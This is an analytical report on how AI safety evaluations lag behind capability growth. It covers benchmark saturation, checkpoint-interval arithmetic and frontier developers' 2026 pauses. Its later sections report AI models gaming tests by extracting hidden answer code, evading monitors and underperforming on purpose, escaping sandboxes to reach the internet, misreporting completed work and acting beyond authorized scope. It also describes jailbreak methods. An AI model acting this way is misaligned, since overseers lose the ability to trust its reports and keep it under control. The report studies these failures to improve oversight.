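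A record of elicitation effort would include staff time, tools and the computation allowed per attempt. The developer should also note whether an outsider has repeated the result. METR (2025) names two standards that could help. STREAM covers how to report the rigor of a test, and AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

Safeguards need their own measure, and the UK institute uses the time an expert takes to break them. One system fell in 10 minutes to a publicly known attack. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new attack. Two results are too few to show that safeguards double in strength about every five weeks, as a line through them would suggest, and both come from biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. Some other recent systems still failed against basic attacks, and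 the institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested.

Developers also cannot assume that stronger models have stronger safeguards, so they cannot use a capability series in place of an assurance series. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defenses.

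### A ledger for one model

A ledger lists these measures together, with a row for each danger. The example below is for an invented model called Heron. Its developer wants to release it as a public chat assistant and let it run experiments inside the company with little supervision.

| Danger | Capability result | Limit of the test | Age and elicitation | Safeguards | Repeated by outsiders | Entry |
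|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 97% on expert questions | No room left | 1 month; two weeks' work | Experts took 12 hours to break them; policy requires 10 | Yes | Capability unclear, safeguards sufficient |
| Cyberattack | 4-hour horizon; threshold is 16 hours | Tasks up to 32 hours | 1 month; two weeks' work | Not yet required | Yes | Below threshold |
| Automated AI research | 10-hour horizon; threshold is 20 hours | Tasks up to 12 hours | 5 months, on an earlier version; one day's work | Monitoring tested only on one-hour jobs | No | Cannot tell |
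| Sabotage by the model | No attempts in 300 runs | Cannot rule out rates under 1% | 1 month; two weeks' work | Monitor caught 70 of 100 planted attempts; policy requires 95 | No | Safeguards insufficient |
| Manipulation of users | No test | None | None | None | No | Unknown |

The public release depends mainly on biology, cyberattack and manipulation. Heron scores near the maximum on the biology questions, so they can't show whether it is dangerous, but outsiders have confirmed that its safeguards meet the required standard. Heron is well below the cyber threshold on a test that can still measure stronger models. The developer has no evidence on manipulation. It could limit the possible harm by starting with a few thousand users, and build a manipulation test before it opens access to everyone.

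The internal use should not go ahead. The research result is old, comes from a quick test, and is close to the length of the longest task in the suite. If Heron's horizon has doubled every four months since then, it is now about 24 hours, which is over the threshold and twice as long as anything the suite can measure. The monitor also misses 30 of every 100 planted sabotage attempts. Staff could still use Heron if a person approves each action.

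The developer can also use the ledger to decide what to do next. Another month of biology questions would not change any decision, but a better monitor and a set of longer research tasks could change the second one.

### How far apart can checkpoints be?

Heron's cyber result won't stay valid forever. Suppose that capability doubles every *D* months and that the threshold is *b* times the level just measured. The frontier will reach the threshold after *D* × log₂(*b*) months, where log₂(*b*) is the number of doublings in the margin. If testing takes *E* months, the developer must start the next round at least that long beforehand, because it will keep improving its models while the tests run. The longest safe interval between checkpoints is therefore

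*D* × log₂(*b*) − *E*.

For cyberattack, the threshold is four times Heron's horizon, or two doublings away. The horizon doubles every four months and testing takes one month, so the interval is 4 × 2 − 1 = 7 months. Heron's result is a month old, so the next check is due within six months. In the research row, the threshold was only twice the measured horizon, or one doubling away, so the interval is 4 × 1 − 1 = 3 months. That result is five months old, so the check is two months overdue.

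With one month of testing, the published doubling times lead to very different schedules:

| Doubling time | Interval with a twofold margin | Interval with a fourfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (UK AI Security Institute, cyber tasks to 2025) | 7 months | 15 months |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 5.4 months | 11.9 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | 7 months |
| 3.6 months (Faisal, November 2026) | 2.6 months | 6.2 months |
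| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 1.9 months | 4.8 months |

It is safer to plan around a short doubling time. If a developer waits seven months because it assumes a four-month doubling time, but the true figure is 89 days, its best model will be past the threshold by about two-thirds when the results arrive. If it instead assumes a doubling time that is too short, it will run an unnecessary round of tests.

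Automated testing could plausibly take one month. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, even though the roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day. Its staff have to set up access, work out how to get the best performance from the model, restart failed runs, and check by hand for cheating. Human trials take much longer. In the fourfold example, a six-month laboratory study would leave only two months between checkpoints, and for a nine-month study the formula gives an interval of minus one month. The frontier would then cross the threshold before the study ended, however early it began, so the developer would need a larger margin or would have to stop and wait.

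Measurement error also reduces the margin. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. If Heron's true cyber horizon could be eight hours rather than four, one of the two doublings may already have happened, and the interval shrinks from seven months to three. For Claude Opus 4.6, a fourfold margin above the 12-hour estimate would have put the threshold at 48 hours, which is within METR's error bars, so a developer could not have claimed any safe interval on that evidence.

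The formula also assumes steady growth, but capability can jump when a new model arrives. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. A developer should therefore test every substantially stronger model when it appears and use the formula to set the longest wait between tests. If possible, it should also calculate the doubling time from its internal models, since public ones may understate the pace.

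### Building tests for later models

The same arithmetic applies to the tests themselves. Suppose that developers need to measure 16-hour tasks today and that a new suite takes six months to build. If the horizon doubles every four months, there will be one and a half doublings in that time, so the suite has to reach

16 × 2^(6/4) ≈ 45 hours

on the day it is ready. With a doubling time of 89 days, it has to reach about 66 hours. If it is to stay useful for another six months at the slower of these rates, it needs tasks of 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. Starting from the 40-hour work week that Faisal gives for GPT-6 Astra, a suite begun now would need tasks of about 113 hours at delivery.

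A team that designs its tests for the current model will therefore finish them too late. It has to design them for the model that will exist when the tests are ready. Some of the tasks will have to be too hard for any current model, so the team will learn little from them at first.

### Existing attempts

Among public documents, the UK institute's trends report comes closest to showing capability and assurance side by side. It covers both capabilities and safeguards, and one of its charts plots robustness against capability. But the institute says it does not intend the report as a forecast or a comparison of specific models. For example, the report doesn't name the system whose safeguards were broken in 10 minutes, so nobody could use that result to decide whether the system should stay on the market.

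Anthropic's Risk Reports cover both capability and assurance for particular models, but they can go out of date quickly. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached its threshold for automated research. It invited METR to examine the claim, and in October METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of that speed-up. AI's own contribution would then be just short of a doubling. Given METR's wide range of uncertainty, that is close enough to the threshold to put the August judgment in doubt.

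The timing matters because Anthropic plans to have specific protections in place when it reaches this threshold, including stronger defenses against theft and monitoring of all its AI development activity. If it has already crossed the threshold, any unfinished protections are late. Anthropic's safety roadmap shows whether the company has completed its projects. To show whether they are keeping up with capability, Anthropic would also have to state what level of capability makes each one necessary and how far away that level is.

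OpenAI's November update also includes figures for both capability and assurance. Documented work on safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose by 77 percent from January to September, while agents' success on the shorter research tasks doubled between March and October. Comparing the two increases can't establish how far safety lags behind capability, because workweeks measure effort, not how many dangers OpenAI can now test for or whether its monitors catch more than they did. OpenAI argues that laboratories should have to publish indicators of AI-driven research acceleration, and that requirement could also cover the measures in the ledger.

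Outsiders can't track capability and assurance side by side for most companies. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, an annual survey of the field, found that frontier developers consistently report results on capability benchmarks but leave most safety benchmarks blank. A blank could mean that the company never ran the test or that it didn't publish the result.

Annual surveys are also slow. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between editions. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write that the International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, began publishing interim updates in October 2025 because of this kind of speed. By then, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5 to about 25 percent in less than a year.

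### Can one number express the gap?

Assurance has no single unit, so it is hard to summarize in one figure, such as "assurance is nine months behind." The ledger contains hours of expert attack, percentages, dates and yes-or-no answers, and nobody knows how many hours of resistance to jailbreaks should count as much as one independent replication. A single figure would be easy to publish and for a regulator to act on, but it would depend largely on the weights chosen.

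Averaging the months of remaining validity across tests can hide expired evidence, even though months put different tests on the same scale. Heron's cyber evidence is valid for another six months, and its research evidence expired two months ago. The average is two months remaining, so the developer could advertise that its assurance was ahead of capability while it had no current evidence about the use it was planning.

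Coverage figures are just as easy to distort. A company with a good test for cyberattack and none for manipulation covers one of two dangers. If it splits cyberattack into four kinds and tests each, it covers four of five dangers, even though it still has no test for manipulation.

Epoch's index also has an arbitrary scale, and people find it useful. But Epoch can build it because many models have scores on the same public benchmarks. An assurance index would need many developers to run the same safeguard tests and publish the results. Even then, an average would suit capability better than safety. A model that is weak at coding and very good at mathematics may well deserve a middling score for general ability, but excellent protection against biological misuse doesn't make up for a monitor that misses sabotage.

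A decision should therefore depend on the weakest row that matters for the proposed use. Months of validity are still useful within a row if someone has measured both the model's distance from a threshold and how fast capability is growing. Heron's developer has measured neither for manipulation, so any number of months in that row would be a guess.

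## Why do evaluations fall behind capability?

Heron's developer is invented, but real developers' evidence has the same weaknesses. Some tests give every new model a near-top score, some include too few long tasks, and some dangers have no test at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an "evaluation gap". Developers struggle to produce reliable evidence in time, and tests run before release often fail to predict what a model does afterward. The report found that pre-release testing had become harder over the previous year.

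### Models outgrow the tests

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 percent. On September 3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, which the ARC Prize Foundation, the test's operator, treats as the score to compare across models. When the foundation ran Astra with context-management features designed by OpenAI, the model scored 99.9 percent. Whether the test is saturated therefore depends on the software around the model.

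Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best score was about 5 percent. About 14 months later, in September 2026, Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

These are fast cases, but saturation is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly or very highly saturated. The study measured saturation by how close the best models' scores are to each other, so a benchmark can count as saturated even if those scores are well below 100 percent.

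A developer can use a danger test to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the model fails the test. The developer loses that argument when the test saturates, whereas researchers lose a way to rank models when a mathematics benchmark saturates. A danger test can also stop being useful long before models reach the maximum score, because the developer was willing to rule out the danger only below a certain score.

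Claude Opus 4.6 became too capable for Anthropic's tests in two areas, cybersecurity and automated AI research. It solved nearly all the hacking challenges in Cybench when given 30 attempts at each, and 66 percent of those in another set, CyberGym, when given one. Anthropic considered all its current cyber tests saturated and said it could no longer use them to track progress. Its staff also saw signs of skills that the tests did not capture and that they had expected only from later models. In automated AI research, the model roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set in advance as the limit for easily ruling out the capability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of the 16 thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher.

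The survey was a poor substitute for a test. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the lowest answer available on the main question was "Unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50 percent. Someone who put the chance at 40 percent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at one in a thousand. Five people initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. One never directly answered the question.

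METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied partly on its own tests of the model and partly on evidence that was available only because Anthropic had already released it. In months of public use, no one had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research.

Tests of safeguards also saturate, although a high score on them is a good result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retires two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document to take over an agent, because recent models had saturated them. On a newer test, the model's rate of resisting attacks rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, which means the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77 to 0.21 percent. A safeguard test can stay informative near the top of its scale if it is large enough to count rare failures, but it still covers only the kinds of attack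 it contains. As a partial check on this limitation, half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training.

### Good tests are slow to build

In *The Evals Gap* (2024), Apollo Research warned that developers and governments were relying on tests that did not exist yet, and that the available tests fell short of those needed for rigorous safety claims. Building a single good test suite could take a small research team several months of full-time work. Running the tests was often only about 10 percent of the total effort, so funding for test runs would not produce many new tests. Apollo Research thought most existing suites worked only as spot checks because they covered so few of the ways each danger could arise.

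Apollo Research used SWE-bench as an example of how hard evaluation work is. SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 real software problems that many people treated as a proxy for the ability to automate AI research, but many of the problems turned out to be underspecified or unsolvable. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per problem, and published 500 good ones in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

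Eighteen months later, OpenAI gave up on that version as well. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. If the 82 or so faulty problems are effectively unsolvable, a model can score at most about 84 percent on the whole set without cheating. The best score was 80.9 percent, which left room for only about three points of improvement.

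Models had also seen some of the answers, because the problems come from public code that developers use for training. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. Leaked answers raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, so nobody can tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a score that is too low is the worse error because it can make a capable model look weak.

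OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

The audit figures suggest that some of the high scores included passes that models did not earn by solving the task. Engineers judged 34.1 percent of the tasks broken, and in 9.4 percent of all tasks the main fault was overly lenient tests. A model that passed every sound task and every lenient one would score about 75 percent. The best model scored higher, so it must have passed some tasks that were broken in other ways. Lucky guesses may explain part of this. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial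 Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Benchmarks outside coding have similar problems. Epoch's correction of FrontierMath in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. People who publish benchmarks also rarely say how precise the results are. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, which found that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

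Longer tasks also make measuring how long people take more expensive. As an invented example, suppose a team has three professionals attempt each of 50 tasks that take 40 hours. That is 6,000 hours of skilled work, or about three years for one person. Hiring more people shortens the wait, but never below the length of a single task. If the best models' time horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every four months, it will reach 640 hours after 16 months. A person needs nearly four months to work 640 hours, so the horizon would almost double again before the first human results came in.

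Some tests for dangerous capabilities avoid this limit because they do not require measuring how long a human takes to do the task. To learn whether a model can break into a copy of a company network, testers only have to build the copy and see whether the model gets in.

### Too few long tasks

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or longer. The estimate for any strong model therefore depends on a handful of results, and a small change in how METR scores them can change the estimate substantially.

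That happened in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the 50 percent time horizon in three ways:

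| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, that gap is about 18 months of progress. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust.

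None of the scoring rules is clearly right, because a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure may miss a real ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Better-sealed test environments would help more than a better rule. The instructions may matter too, since METR thinks their wording can affect how often models cheat.

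METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The conclusion was reasonable, but a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, which a fresh measurement is supposed to detect.

### Models that recognize tests

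Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two, which is called evaluation awareness. It can affect capability tests, since models in experiments have sometimes performed below their real ability. It does more damage to alignment tests, which are meant to find out what a model does when nobody is testing it.

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, its good behavior has more than one explanation. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Anthropic reports signs that Claude Opus 4.6 might take part in harmful misuse more often in realistic conditions than its tests suggested. Anthropic also offered a more reassuring explanation, that wondering whether a request is a test is simply part of how the model spots misuse, in which case the good behavior would carry over to real use. Mowshowitz thinks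 it should not be very hard to test which explanation is correct.

One way to check is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

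OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI also points out that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. But six days after the launch, it expanded the limitations in the system card. It now warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh this absence alongside evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

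METR had described this difficulty in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible faults somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported them, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones. METR said it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. Astra partly fits this description, with half as many flags and less revealing reasoning. Training may have improved its behavior, made its misbehavior harder to see, or both.

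The simulation supports the claim that OpenAI's monitors found less misbehavior in Astra than in its predecessor, but a model that had learned to hide its misbehavior would also produce fewer flags. Showing that Astra misbehaves less would also require evidence that the monitors are as good at catching Astra as they were at catching its predecessor, and OpenAI's own results cast some doubt on that. METR thinks outsiders cannot check such a claim in an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI agrees that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning.

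By September 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", for reasons it had discussed in its August Risk Report. It cited recently disclosed incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cyber evaluations. Those evaluations were meant to measure hacking skill, so Anthropic learned about its models' alignment largely by accident.

### Dangers without a test

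A team can test only for what it has thought of. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers who bypassed models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. A set of refusal tests written entirely in the present tense would have missed this, however large it was.

Harm can also come from changes that look unrelated to safety. In another study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They scored about the same on benchmarks as the more reliable versions, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have approved the change.

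Even when a developer tests for a danger, the results may differ in another setting. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) finds that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the test's format. Developers often question a model directly, with multiple-choice answers, when customers will use it as an agent that writes freely and uses other software. Developers can't predict the size of the difference from one format alone, so they can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

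Open-ended red-teaming is the usual remedy, since people who look for problems without a fixed list may find some that nobody expected. But the results depend on who is on the team, what tools they have and how long they try. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low.

Many tests are created after a failure. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it widely only after its models had broken into Hugging Face. When nobody has named a danger, assurance starts to lag as soon as the ability appears, and the months of building a test can't begin until someone notices it. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI site, recommends testing systems throughout their lives, both inside and outside controlled environments. The essay does not claim that this would reveal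 every danger, but it should at least shorten the wait before someone notices one.

### Does the lag have to grow?

Apollo Research expected the gap to widen if nobody acted. A more capable model can do more things, so it needs more tests, and each test has to be more complex. Apollo also thought more people, money and time could close the gap. Governments have since added some capacity, and 11 jurisdictions now have AI safety institutes or similar bodies that test models.

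If a test takes six months to build and the time horizon doubles every four months, as in the earlier example, the horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8 while the team builds the test. Later tests will fall behind by the same factor as long as neither figure changes. Measured in doublings, the lag grows only if tests take longer to build or capability doubles faster. Both are plausible, since tasks are getting longer and METR's estimates of the doubling time are much shorter for the period since 2024.

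AI can help build tests, but it also speeds up capability growth. If AI cut the building time in the example to three months, the horizon would grow by a factor of only about 1.7 while the test was being built. If it also cut the doubling time to two months, the factor would be back at 2.8. To keep the gap from widening, test-building has to speed up at least as much as capability growth does.

AI already helps check tests. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect, and five engineers reviewed each of those. That took 1,430 reviews instead of the 3,655 a full check would have taken. OpenAI says flaws are easier to find now than they were a short time ago. But the help has limits. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the suspect tasks broken, while the engineers judged 249 broken. And because the engineers reviewed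 only suspect tasks, nobody knows how many faults the filter missed among the other 445.

AI is also good at attacking a model's safeguards. OpenAI uses a system called GPT-Red to generate prompt injections and jailbreaks, both to train its models and to test them. These tests can get harder as models improve, because a stronger model can also be a stronger attacker. They are less useful for finding kinds of failure that the attacker hasn't been told to look for.

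Researchers may also be able to learn more from old tests. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines how models solve tasks that they all get right. Two students can both score 100 percent on an exam, but if one needed far more false starts, a teacher could guess who would do better on a harder exam. The researchers used earlier models as a reference to predict how a new model would do on harder tasks. They found that records of correct solutions still contain information about capability after the scores have stopped separating the models. This could keep a saturated test useful while researchers build its replacement. But a forecast based on easy tasks is weaker evidence than seeing the model fail a hard one.

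Deciding what to test has proved harder to automate, as METR found with the model-designed evaluations in its November update. Relying on AI also creates a conflict of interest when a model helps to run its own evaluations. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations and to analyze the results. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the measurement of its own capabilities. Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous aims in the model, though that finding also came from evaluations. A developer could avoid the conflict by giving the work to an older model, but the work would be slower.

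Trials with people are the hardest to speed up. AI can help design and analyze a study of whether novices could make a pathogen, but the novices still need weeks in a laboratory. If capability starts to double faster, these trials will fall further behind, even if automated tests keep up.

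## What have developers done when the evidence fell short?

When developers could not show that a model was below a threshold, they usually released it anyway with extra protections. Where tests were inconclusive, some relied on the opinions of their staff. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also began to hold back research, training runs, internal use and finished models. Most of these holds lasted weeks, and the companies themselves decided when to end them.

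### Extra protection without a finding

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, the protections it had designed for models that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not found that the model could do this, but said in its announcement that it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for every earlier model. In one trial, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model as people who had only the internet. Anthropic could not dismiss that result, but it could not treat it as proof either. It added programs called classifiers that screen conversations for weapons-related requests, and it tightened security around the model's weights.

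OpenAI took the same approach two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as High in biology and chemistry, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. When it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, again because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

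None of these designations had a natural end. To lift one, a developer would need a test that clears the model, and the next model is normally stronger and harder to clear.

Precautionary treatment is attractive because the developer can still sell the model. But when OpenAI began to suspect that Astra was Critical, it could not apply the next set of protections and carry on, because it had not yet decided what those protections would be.

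### Staff opinion in place of tests

In November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 heavy users of its coding tool about Claude Opus 4.5, and none of them thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. It later surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, and METR criticized the answer choices in that survey. Both surveys supported a decision to go ahead.

Expert opinion can also count against a model. OpenAI based its first warning about Astra on several days of preliminary tests and on assessments by outside experts, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). It makes sense to act on weaker evidence when it points to danger, because a mistaken reassurance could do far more harm than the delay caused by a mistaken warning. People who work with a model every day may notice abilities that no test measures. But a group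 of 16 or 18 colleagues can't say much about rare behavior, and they work for the company that wants to release the model.

### OpenAI's holds in July and August

OpenAI's first pause came immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July. It stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the affected workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. OpenAI lacked evidence that its research systems could contain the models. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was staff use of frontier models and the most advanced training runs. The monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

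The hold on Astra began on August 7, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It paused all Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger encryption of the weights (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for training and evaluations. It moved safety and alignment work into compliant environments first, and on August 18 a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move.

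Nobody appears to have ordered OpenAI to hold Astra back. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Before OpenAI had finished assessing how dangerous the model was, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that the company was working to make it generally available because it did not want to reserve powerful models for a chosen few.

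OpenAI began rolling out Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. By then, further assessment had removed the doubt about Astra's capability and confirmed the danger. Fortune (2026) reported that month that Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI went ahead because it considered its safeguards sufficient.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and used the time to harden its research environments, attack them in tests, and extend its monitoring. According to an August report by Fortune (2026), the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made the work more urgent. Fortune describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any part of its development over safety.

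OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28 while it waited for evidence of alignment from smaller runs, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). It had not stated in advance what the smaller runs needed to show, so outsiders can't tell whether the results met a standard or just reassured the company.

OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". That is credible, since engineers had to rebuild systems that researchers were using every day. Such cost and delays might tempt a developer to resume early, so it would have been useful to write down the conditions for resuming beforehand.

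### The September pause

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again on September 20, after one of them reached the internet. This pause also covered use of its frontier models inside the company. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reports that OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

OpenAI's monitoring had caught the incident quickly, but the company did not know how many similar gaps its containment had. To find out, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and some succeeded. They exploited previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. Agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet, and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them, according to The Tribune's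 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the fault in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Even a developer that installs every available update can therefore have vulnerabilities that a capable agent may find.

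OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, barred internet access, and improved how it monitors and shuts down runs. It resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, and disclosed this on October 23.

OpenAI had better evidence for resuming than it had when it stopped, because its systems had since either withstood a deliberate attack or been repaired after failing. But OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that take more effort could still exist, and these models are good at long, difficult tasks.

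Outsiders had not confirmed the repairs either. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling potentially misaligned AI systems, had found several other vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organizations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Their review was separate from the September pause, and neither had a say in when training resumed.

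### A finished model that OpenAI did not release

On September 28, with that training still paused, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The training pause did not include this model, according to Mint, which carried the *Wall Street Journal*'s report. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

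Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas, honesty and what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". On honesty, it did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. On scope authorization, it would continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

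The second fault may be a side effect of an improvement. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, and that a developer has to balance this against keeping a model within its instructions. A model that gives up less easily at an obstacle is also more likely to go around one that someone put there on purpose. OpenAI's agents had done something similar in July, on a much larger scale.

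Jain told CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain called the bar "extremely high", but outsiders cannot tell from that description where it is. The comparison with the previous model is more informative. A developer may not know how much deception is tolerable, but it can still require a new model to be no worse than the one people already use. However, this standard accepts whatever faults the older model has.

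"Cancellation" describes the decision better than Beaumont's "delay", because OpenAI said it would concentrate on making later models safer. It expects those models to be even more capable, so the fix for GPT-6.1 Astra's faults has to work on a stronger model than the one that showed them.

The timing suggests that the decision had a commercial cost. OpenAI announced it one day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched new models and services.

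### Three holds at Anthropic

Anthropic had already held back Mythos from February to June 2026, sharing it with selected organizations from April. In October, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes the remark and notes that this longer delay got far less public attention than the ones that followed.

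On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described three more holds. They apply to different models at different stages:

| What Anthropic held back | What it considered inadequate | How long | What would end the hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next frontier model | Protection of the weights, and alignment | November to January, at least six weeks | Enough progress on safety and security, in Anthropic's judgment |
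| General release of new frontier models | Classifiers that detect misuse | Open-ended | Classifiers that meet the standard for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Testing, monitoring and controls | While testing continued | Further tests and stronger controls |

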